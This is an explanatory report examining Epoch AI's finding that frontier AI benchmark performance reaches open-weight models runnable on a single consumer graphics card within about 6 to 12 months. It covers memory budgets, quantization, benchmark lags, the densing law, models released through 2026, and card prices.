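# Epoch AI's finding that frontier AI performance reaches home hardware within a year

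## What Epoch AI claimed and what fits on a home graphics card

On 15 August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published a short analysis of how quickly the performance of the best AI models becomes available on home computers. They compared those models with freely downloadable ones that fit on a single gaming graphics card, and found that the downloadable models matched the benchmark scores the best models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch first published the piece as "Frontier AI capabilities can be run at home within a year or less" and now lists it as "Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year".

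Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the capabilities of AI systems and forecasts their effects on the economy. It also evaluates new models itself and builds tests for them, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as it explains in *Making sense of AI*.

Somala and Emberson measured a past lag, using models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Both titles use the present tense, so they can easily be read as a forecast. Predicting that today's best model will run at home in a year requires the separate assumption that the lag will stay the same.

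The measurement depends on which models a home computer can run. Epoch determined this by calculating how much memory a model needs.

### What fills the memory

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. A "32B" model has 32 billion of them. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes them one at a time. Each new token requires a long calculation with the parameters, so the parameters have to be stored in memory that the processor can read very fast.

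Some developers publish their models' parameters (also called weights), so anyone can download and run the models. These are called open-weight models, and they include the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, run only through their developer's service. A frontier model is the model that performs best on benchmarks, out of all those available at a given date. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. In Epoch's data, the frontier models are all closed.

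The fast processor in a home computer is the graphics card, or GPU, which has its own memory (VRAM) separate from the computer's ordinary memory. Epoch worked with two consumer GPUs, each the top gaming card of its generation. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 4090* page lists the RTX 4090 with 24 GB of VRAM, and its *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists the successor, the RTX 5090, with 32 GB.

A 32B model stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter takes 64 GB, twice what the larger card holds. Quantization makes it fit by rounding each parameter to a coarser value that needs fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes about 16 GB. The rounding errors are small, but they can reduce the quality of the output.

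VRAM holds a model's KV cache as well as its weights. When the model writes a token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on all the text so far. For every earlier token, each layer of the model needs two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value". Recomputing them at every step would be very slow, so the software stores them in the cache. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes, so a model that fits comfortably at the start of a conversation can run out of memory later.

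### Epoch's memory budget

Epoch adds up three items:

VRAM = weights + KV cache + overhead

Epoch assumes the weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter. Four bits are half a byte, and the rest holds the extra numbers that 4-bit formats store alongside the rounded weights. It assumes the cache holds 8,000 tokens of text at one byte per stored number, in a model with the depth and width of Meta's Llama models, which comes to 6.6 GiB. It allows 2 GiB of overhead for the software that drives the card. A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 1.074 billion bytes, while a gigabyte (GB) is a billion. Epoch therefore converts the cards' advertised memory sizes to 22.37 GiB for the RTX 4090 and 29.80 GiB for the RTX 5090.

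On the RTX 4090, 22.37 − 6.6 − 2 leaves 13.77 GiB, or 14.8 billion bytes, for weights. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, that is room for about 27 billion parameters. On the RTX 5090, 29.80 − 6.6 − 2 leaves 21.20 GiB, or room for about 42 billion parameters. Epoch gives the ceiling as about 40 billion.

In the study itself, Epoch applied limits of 28B for the RTX 4090 era and 40B for the RTX 5090 era. The rounding makes no difference, because Epoch's list of small models has nothing between 27B and 31B and nothing above 33B. It does matter whether the 32B class falls above or below the limit, since several of the strongest open-weight models of 2024 and 2025 were about that size.

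### Is the budget right?

Epoch notes that the budget is generous for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. It had found earlier that the average output of such models was growing fivefold a year. By August 2025 some averaged 20,000 tokens, a length that Epoch estimates requires a 15 GiB cache. Epoch does not give the resulting limits on model size, but its formula implies about 25B parameters on the RTX 5090 and 11B on the RTX 4090. By those figures, a 32B reasoning model would not fit on either card while doing the long reasoning that produced its score.

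But the 15 GiB figure, like the 6.6 GiB one, looks much too high for the models in question. The size of a KV cache follows from a model's design:

cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parallel units of attention within a layer. Each head had its own keys and values in older designs, but in many newer models several heads share a set, which shrinks the cache in proportion. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists 64 layers for Qwen3-32B, with 64 query heads but only 8 heads that store keys and values. The report leaves out the head size, but *CompKV* (2026), a paper on managing long caches, gives it as 128.

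That makes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 = 131,072 numbers per token. At one byte each, as Epoch assumes, a text of 8,192 tokens (8K) needs 1 GiB, and a text of 20,000 tokens needs 2.4 GiB. Even at two bytes per number, the 8K cache is only 2 GiB, less than a third of Epoch's figure. If all 64 heads stored their own keys and values, the 8K cache would take 8 GiB at one byte per number, which is closer to Epoch's 6.6. I suspect Epoch assumed a model whose heads don't share keys and values, though its description doesn't make this clear.

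Later designs need even less. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), only one layer in four in Qwen3.5 uses full attention and so keeps a cache that grows with every token. A commenter in anana_'s forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* put the cache of a 27B Qwen model at 13 GB for 200,000 tokens. At that rate, 8,000 tokens take about half a gigabyte.

Epoch's conversion from GB to GiB probably also makes the budget too strict. NVIDIA's pages list 24 GB and 32 GB without specifying whether the units are decimal or binary. But memory chips come in binary sizes, and a card sold as 24 GB normally holds 24 GiB. If that is true of these cards, Epoch undercounted the memory by about 1.6 GiB on the smaller card and 2.2 GiB on the larger one.

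The table shows how far each assumption moves the ceiling. Epoch published the first row. The other ceilings are this report's own calculations using Epoch's formula. They are rough because a model larger than Qwen3-32B would usually need a somewhat larger cache too.

| Assumptions | KV cache | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's budget, 8K tokens | 6.6 GiB | 27B | 40B |
| Epoch AI's cache for 20,000 tokens | 15 GiB | 11B | 25B |
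| Qwen3-32B's cache, 8K tokens | 1 GiB | 39B | 53B |
| Qwen3-32B's cache, 20,000 tokens | 2.4 GiB | 36B | 50B |
| Epoch AI's budget, cards with a full 24 and 32 GiB | 6.6 GiB | 31B | 47B |

With a realistic cache, a 32B model fits on both cards, even when it writes 20,000 tokens. The commenter in anana_'s thread who gave the 13 GB figure partly confirmed this by running a 4-bit 31B model on a single RTX 3090, an older card with 24 GB, at 40 tokens per second, though only with short texts. For the months before the RTX 5090, whose expected launch date was 30 January 2025 according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090* page, Epoch's 28B limit excludes 32B models such as QwQ-32B-Preview of November 2024. Including them would tend to shorten the lag, so Epoch's limit is conservative on this point.

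### Squeezing in larger models

Users can run a model above the ceiling by rounding its parameters more coarsely. At about 2 bits per parameter, the weights take half the space Epoch allows for, which would double its ceilings to roughly 55B and 84B. The rounding errors also grow, and Epoch warns of a significant loss of quality.

Even 4-bit compression may have drawbacks that don't show up in a memory budget. One user in anana_'s thread compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3.8 27B on a programming task. The results were about equally good, but the 4-bit version wrote two to three times as much reasoning, apparently because it made more mistakes and had to recover from them. This was one person's test, and the user allowed that the particular files or software could explain the difference. It is still relevant to Epoch's comparison, because Epoch assumed 4-bit weights when it sized the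 models but describes no tests of the compressed versions on a gaming card. It collected the models' scores from Artificial Analysis (a firm that tests AI models), its own benchmarking hub and the developers. If compression lowers the scores, the lag for someone at home is longer than the published one.

The other way is offloading, which keeps part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and the rest on the card. Ordinary memory is cheaper and usually larger than VRAM. The quality does not change, but the text comes out slowly because ordinary memory is far slower and the model has to use it for every token. Epoch excluded both methods from its main estimate and expected that accepting their drawbacks would reduce the lag "modestly".

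Offloading is most attractive for sparse models, which Epoch's rule also puts at the greatest disadvantage. A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model has much of its network split into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, while a dense model uses all its parameters every time. *Memory Inception* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but activates only about 3.3 billion per token. This reduces computation and makes the model fast, but it doesn't save space. All the blocks have to stay available because the next token may need different ones.

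Qwen's largest model of that generation activates 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. Those 22 billion would fit on an RTX 4090, but at 4 bits the whole model needs about 118 GiB, four times the memory of an RTX 5090. Epoch acknowledges that limiting VRAM puts sparse models at a disadvantage. The limit applies to total parameters, and a sparse model usually does worse than a dense one with the same total, though better than a dense one with the same number of active parameters. Even so, the top small model in Epoch's data on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, was a sparse one, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

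### What the card costs

Epoch wrote in 2025 that "anyone" could run such models on an RTX 5090 for "under $2500". The memory calculation has held up better than the price. On 15 November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* that the card started at $6,599 at Newegg, a large American online retailer. That is more than three times NVIDIA's list price and about 2.6 times Epoch's figure. Resellers had asked as much as $9,500 when the card disappeared from online shops in the United States, according to the same outlet's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*.

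The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, the component that determines which models fit on a card. The card makers Asus and Gigabyte blamed the shortage when they raised prices in January, The Next Web reported, and they later raised them again. Prices have also risen for cards below the top of the range. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) put the increase across graphics cards at 35% in three months.

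The card's price does not affect the lag that Epoch measured, which depends on what fits on the card. People who bought an RTX 5090 in 2025 pay only for electricity to run each new model that fits. Someone without a card in late 2026 has to spend over $6,000 on that one component, or settle for a card with less memory and run a smaller model.

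## How the lag was calculated and what it came to

To calculate the lag, Epoch drew one straight line through the frontier models' scores over time and another through those of the open-weight models that fit on one consumer GPU, then worked out how many months apart the lines were. It did this for four measures of performance and got average lags of 6.3 to 12.4 months.

### The four measures

GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators kept the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* reports an accuracy of 65% for PhD-level experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Those percentages probably describe the full set of 448 questions, since the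 expert checkers answered all 198 correctly.

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, including mathematics, law and psychology. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) write in *MMLU-Pro* that they built it because the best models had bunched together at 86% to 87% on its predecessor, MMLU. They gave the old questions to eight small models and removed the 5,886 that more than four of them answered correctly. Then they added harder questions and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which makes a guess less likely to be right. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, scored 72.6%.

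Epoch chose these two benchmarks because they test knowledge and reasoning broadly, many models had scores on them, and they had stayed "unsaturated" for a fairly long time. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. That last reason no longer holds. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its Intelligence Index in January 2026 and GPQA-Diamond in September, when it called GPQA-Diamond saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). MMLU-Pro scores were already flattening in Epoch's data, where the best frontier score rose only from 84 in December 2024 to 87 in August 2025.

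Visitors to LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into Elo scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Epoch used LM Arena's style-adjusted scores, which reduce the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers.

The fourth measure is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Epoch used as a summary of overall performance. Version 2.2, the current version when Epoch published, included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so Epoch warns that these three measures are correlated. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent tests would be.

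### Choosing the models and the scores

Epoch's own benchmarking hub focuses on frontier models and has few small ones. To find strong models within its size limit for home hardware (28B parameters, later 40B), Epoch searched the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. That ranking ended in February 2025, so Epoch used data from Artificial Analysis to check and extend its list of models.

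Epoch took each home model's benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis if available, then from its own hub. It used developers' scores only as a last resort because they tend to be slightly higher than those from outside testers. Epoch left out some potentially important models that had no score from any of these sources. If one of them was better than the listed models, the true lag was shorter than the published one.

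The mixture of sources matters most for GPQA-Diamond. Epoch took the frontier scores from its own hub but most of the home models' scores from Artificial Analysis, and two testers can get different results from the same model. The best frontier score rose from 31% in June 2023 to 87% in July 2025, or about 2.2 points a month. If one tester's method consistently produced scores three points higher, the lag would shift by more than a month. Chance can also change a score by that much, since a score of 75% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points.

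### From two lines to a lag

For each group and each measure, Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of the top models by release date:

score = a + b × date

Here *b* is the slope, the number of points gained per year. Each line reaches a given score *s* on the date (*s* − *a*) / *b*, so the lag at that score is:

lag(s) = (s − a_home) / b_home − (s − a_frontier) / b_frontier

Epoch reports the average distance between the lines, listed here from shortest to longest:

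| Measure | Months between the lines, on average |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 |

The headline figure of "6 to 12 months" is therefore the range of four averages, not a margin of error. The upper end comes from LM Arena. Without LM Arena, the range would have been 6 to 7 months.

A straight line is an odd choice for a percentage because it eventually passes 100%, but Epoch got very similar results with a logistic curve, which levels off near the top.

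Epoch estimated the uncertainty in the slopes by bootstrapping. It drew 500 random samples from the models, allowing repeats within a sample, and fitted a new line to each. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes form the confidence interval. Epoch gives no such intervals for the average lags. Bootstrapping also can't correct for missing models or biased scores, and there are few models to draw from. Only seven home models in Epoch's table set a new LM Arena record for their group when they came out.

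### Checking the averages against single models

For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. The first frontier model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75 in December 2024. The gap was 7.3 months, almost exactly the average.

The lag between a matched pair of models is sensitive to small differences in score. On the Intelligence Index, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53. The first frontier model to pass that score was o3-mini (55), 5.9 months earlier. If the Qwen model had scored one point lower, it would have been matched with o1 (52), and the gap would have been 7.8 months.

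On LM Arena, the same Qwen model scored 1,382. The first frontier model to pass that score was o1 (1,398), again 7.8 months earlier. This lag is far below the published average of 12.4 months, mainly because home models have improved faster. Epoch found that they gained 125 Elo points a year, while frontier models gained 80. At those rates, frontier models take 15 months to gain 100 points and home models take 9.6, so the lag shrinks by 5.4 months for every 100 points. An average over the whole period therefore overstates the lag for the latest models.

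The shrinkage also shows up when the matching runs in the other direction, from each frontier record to the first home model that equalled or beat it:

| Frontier model | Elo | First home model to match it | Elo | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,275 | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | 1,286 | 12.4 months |
| GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | 1,314 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 1,336 | 16.0 months |
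| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 1,322 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 1,336 | 12.2 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 1,363 | 10.0 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1,367 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 | 1,382 | 9.2 months |

No home model in the data had matched o1's 1,398 by August 2025. These waits are longer than the 7.8 months above because a home model has to equal the frontier model's full score, whereas in the earlier comparison the Qwen model scored 16 points below o1.

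A line through the seven record-setting home models in Epoch's table rises by 125 points a year, matching the slope Epoch reports. Epoch's figure of 80 for the frontier matches a line through all 19 frontier models with an Elo score, but a line through only the eight that set records rises by about 91 points a year. Epoch says it fitted its lines to the top models, so it may have applied that rule differently to the two groups. At a score of 1,275, the lag is about 13 months with either frontier slope. At 1,382, it is 7 months with the slope of 80 and 9 months with the slope of 91.

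Neither pair of lines can be used for forecasting. The lines with slopes of 125 and 80 cross in about July 2026, after which home models would be better than the best models in the world. This is impossible by definition, since a home model that took first place would itself be the frontier model. It also didn't happen, as Epoch AI puts even the best open-weight models of any size an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026. Home models did improve faster than the frontier between 2023 and 2025, but either they had to slow down or the frontier had to speed up. The average lags can't be used for forecasting either, because fitting a straight line to the last two years gives no reason to expect the next two to be similar.

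### Do the scores reflect real ability?

LM Arena's lag may be longer partly because of how the site treated different developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of the site's comparisons and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own open-weight models compete on the leaderboard.

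Most of these advantages went to closed models, which would make home models look further behind than they are. But Google also makes the open-weight Gemma models, and these do unusually well on LM Arena. Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini have the same Elo score, 1,363, although Gemma scored 43 on GPQA-Diamond and o3-mini scored 77, so people evidently vote for something that science questions don't measure.

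Epoch expects ordinary benchmarks to bias the result in the opposite direction, because developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks. The lag in real use may therefore be "somewhat longer". Epoch doesn't estimate how much longer, but *How far behind are open models* found that open models trail by more on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones.

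Epoch's table contains some suspicious cases. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61 on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025, slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the best models in the world ten months earlier. But on MMLU-Pro, the small model scored 52 and Claude scored 77. Scores from different sources may explain some of this, and so may the limited number of facts that a 4B model can store. In either case, the GPQA-Diamond score doesn't show that the two models are equally useful.

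### Why small models keep up

Epoch names three causes of the short lag but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The first is that developers of open-weight models have scaled up at about the same rate as the frontier companies. If both groups grow equally fast, the time gap between them stays roughly constant.

The second is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, whose outputs DeepSeek used to train several small Qwen models. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 62.1% for the 32B Qwen model, 49.1% for the 7B and 33.8% for the 1.5B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, even the 1.5B model scored 83.9%, compared with R1's 97.3%. So distillation can preserve a narrow skill in a very small model, but the smaller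 models seem to lose more on broader tests.

Distillation helps developers follow the frontier much more than it helps them overtake it, because the larger model has to exist first. They also need that model's outputs to train on, which they can't get if a frontier company keeps its strongest model private or offers it only to selected customers.

The third cause is better graphics cards. Epoch's model size limit rose from 28B to 40B parameters with the RTX 5090, and its data gives a rough idea of the effect. Under the old limit, the best home model in August 2025 would have been OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which scored 49 on the Intelligence Index, instead of a Qwen model that scored 53. gpt-oss-20B trailed the frontier by eight months, compared with about six for the Qwen model. This was a one-time gain, and another one requires a consumer card with more memory.

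### The densing law

Another study measured directly how fast models of a given ability are shrinking. A team led by Sun Maosong at Tsinghua University published the "densing law" in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. As Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* explains, the team first used a set of reference models to work out how performance rises with size. It then defined a model's capability density as:

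density = parameters of a reference model with equal performance / parameters of the model itself

A 10B model that performs as well as a 30B reference model has a density of 3. Among 51 open models from February 2023 to April 2025, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months. In other words, the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved in that time. After *t* months, a model that started with N₀ parameters has an equal with only:

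N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t / 3.5)

For a 400B model and 12 months, this gives about 37B, just under Epoch's limit for the RTX 5090. The result fits well with a lag of up to a year, but it doesn't show whether frontier models are close to 400B.

GPT-4 provides a rough test of the densing law. OpenAI has never published its size, but Epoch's table lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters. At the law's rate, a 28B model would match a model of that size after 21 months. Home models passed the June 2023 version's GPQA-Diamond score after 10 months and its LM Arena score after 12. The estimate of GPT-4's size may be wrong, and the law describes the densest models at each date, so GPT-4 may not have been one of them. Still, the law is too imprecise to predict when home models will match a particular closed model.

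Osman's 2026 talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, nonetheless cites the law to support a forecast that a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a 744B open-weight model, by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. At the law's rate, it would take about 15 months. Osman's company helps customers run models on their own hardware, so he has an interest in the trend continuing. The published account of his talk notes that the study covered only pretrained base models (models before the later training that turns them into assistants) and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It adds that the pattern does not set a schedule for future models.

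The trend also seems to fail for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models could recall, and estimated the separate effects of size and release date. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was about 1.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that developers have found ways to fit more reasoning, but not more facts, into a given number of parameters, though it doesn't refute the law on the benchmarks the Tsinghua team used.

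That would leave home users with a gap in factual recall that newer models of the same size don't close. In the same study, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 points higher. If that relationship holds, a 40B model released several years from now will still recall fewer facts than a 400B model does today, and its owner will need a search tool or a graphics card with more memory to make up the difference.

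## Tests of the claim since August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, eight days before Epoch published its analysis. If the lag of 6 to 12 months had continued, an open-weight model that fits on one consumer GPU would have matched GPT-5 between February and August 2026. Such models did so on some measures but not all.

### Catching up with GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 85 on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch's table. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 27B in late February 2026, 6.6 months after GPT-5. It scored 86 on the same benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). The scores come from different testers, so the one-point difference means little, but the models were clearly close.

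On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers). Google's Gemma 4 31B, released on 2 April 2026, 7.8 months after GPT-5, scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. GPT-5 generally does best at high effort, though, so both home models were probably slightly below the August 2025 frontier.

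These index scores can't be compared with those from 2025, because Artificial Analysis made version 4.0 of the index much harder. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below when that version came out. The July 2025 release of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the old index, but that doesn't make it better than Qwen3.5 27B, which scored 42 on the new one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, shows a longer lag. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. In a table from May 2026, Epoch AI gave 145 to the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a sparse model from the same family. That is below the 147 scored by OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025, so the lag was at least 10.3 months. Gemma 4 31B appears to be level with the Qwen model, since Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page lists 144 for both the Qwen model and an open-weight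 Google model released on the same day as Gemma. By this measure, home models hadn't reached GPT-5 by April 2026. However, Epoch's 90% interval for the Qwen model is wide, running from 141 to 151, and includes GPT-5's score.

### Qwen3.8 27B

On 14 August 2026, a year and a week after GPT-5's release, Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, which Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)* page dates to 22 April, scored 38. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the new model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and scored one point below two far larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (753B) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion).

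A frontier model had reached 52 on this version by 31 May 2026, so the lag was at least 2.5 months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 57 according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, is in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a ranking dated that day. A commenter in anana_'s thread wrote that Qwen3.8 27B also beat Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. If that is right, and no earlier model scored higher than Opus 4.6, the lag was at most 6.2 months.

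| Home model | Measure | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5 | 6.6 months |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Intelligence Index, early 2026 | GPT-5, medium effort | 6.6 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | Intelligence Index, early 2026 | GPT-5, low effort | 7.8 months |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, hosted | ECI | o3 | at least 10.3 months |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | 2.5 to 6.2 months |

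The score of 52 depends on very long reasoning. The model achieved it at its highest effort setting, and Qubrid, a company that rents out computing power, lists 44 at medium effort and 35 with reasoning off. anana_ noted that the model produced nearly twice as many tokens per task as Qwen3.6 27B, so part of the 14-point gain came from using more computation on each answer.

Harder tests also show much less progress. In Terminal-Bench, a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page lists scores of 79.8% on version 2.1 and 5.6% on version 4.1. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index uses harder tasks than earlier versions, and Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on it.

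The newest home model, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, is a little better. It was released on 4 December 2026, and Artificial Analysis gave it 25 on the current index, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). GPT-6 Luna scored 28. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, so the home model also trails models below the frontier. The new model beat Qwen3.8 27B on 10 of 12 tests in benchmark results that came with the release and were apparently Alibaba's own.

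It is unclear whether Qwen4-35B-A3B meets Epoch's limit of 40 billion parameters. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, counts 35 billion main parameters and another 20.5 billion for "n-gram embeddings", which store information about short sequences of tokens. Together these total 55.5 billion, well over the limit. But the model looks up only a few entries in the embedding tables for each token, so software can probably keep the tables in ordinary memory without much delay. That would explain how a compressed version can run on a 24 GB card, as 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) reports. Epoch's rule of counting total parameters works less well for such a design.

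Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, which jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306, Qwen3.8 27B at 303 and Gemma 4 31B at 254. K2 Horizon 7B scores 263, higher than Gemma with less than a quarter of the parameters. These figures show rapid progress among small models, but they can't be used to measure a lag because the comparison contains no closed models.

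### Facts and hallucinations

Models with the same index score can be good at different things. Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. GPT-5 scored −10 at both medium and low effort, while Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30.

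Small models do badly here because each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information. A method for solving equations takes up some of that capacity, but it works on any number of equations. The birthplace of a minor politician doesn't follow from anything else in the model, so it needs space of its own. Longer reasoning can't produce a fact that the model never stored.

Qwen3.8 27B avoids wrong answers mainly by declining to answer. On version 1.1 of the test, it answered 17.3% of the questions correctly and avoided a wrong answer on 71.4% of the rest. It therefore got about 24% of all questions wrong, for a net score of about −6. This score can't be compared with the −42 above, which comes from a different version of the test. But anana_ noted that the new model's accuracy was slightly lower than that of Qwen3.6 27B, so it doesn't seem to have learned more facts. A model that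 declines to answer is still much more useful than one that invents an answer, especially if it can search the web.

The home models scored higher than GPT-5 on some tests. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46. Gemma 4 31B scored 36% on a hard set of terminal tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at low effort. The lag may have been shorter than the overall scores suggest for people who want help with programming, but it was longer for those who want to ask factual questions without a search tool.

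### Running the models at home

Most published scores describe a model running in a data centre, possibly with uncompressed weights, so a home user may get somewhat worse results. Speed also differs. In erdaltoprak's forum thread *Qwen 3.8 27B*, Willison described asking a 17 GB version of the model, running on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Max chip, to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and then 3,223 tokens of output in 21 minutes, or about 20 tokens per second. He thought the drawing was the best pelican he had seen from a model on his laptop.

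This was one drawing on one laptop, and the cards in Epoch's study are faster. Two owners of an RTX 5090 in the same thread reported 138 and about 160 tokens per second with specialized software, and one of them got a pelican drawing in 3 minutes 20 seconds. Memory still limits long tasks. Another user found that 32,000 tokens of text took 2.5 GB of VRAM and that 128,000 tokens didn't fit. A programming assistant that reads many files can easily need that many.

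### Open models of any size

Several estimates compare the frontier with the best open-weight models of any size, most of which are far too large for a gaming card. In an early article, Epoch AI estimated that these models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of 3.5 months on the ECI since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

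Epoch found that from January to May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11). For each day in that period, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of bootstrap samples. This rule is generous, since a model can pass it and still probably be worse. If the open model must have a strictly higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

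Epoch warns that even this estimate of the lag may be too short, because leading companies don't always release their best models. The comparison covers only released models with enough public benchmark results. datamager, who built a similar index, found that open models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after its release, and that the gap had narrowed by August.

It is tempting to combine these lags with Epoch's figure for home hardware, but they measure different things. At any given score *s*:

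home lag(s) = open lag(s) + extra wait for a home-sized model(s)

Epoch measured the home lag directly against the frontier, so it already includes the open lag, and adding the four months would count them twice. Subtracting them would give the extra wait for home hardware only if both lags were measured for the same score on the same test. Epoch's two averages cover different years, use different benchmarks and apply different rules for when a model has caught up.

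### Public and private benchmarks

The study that found a longer lag for open models on private benchmarks covered eight of these and nine public ones. For most benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every 5% of the score scale. They then measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each threshold. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. From about 110 such gaps, the researchers estimated a current lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

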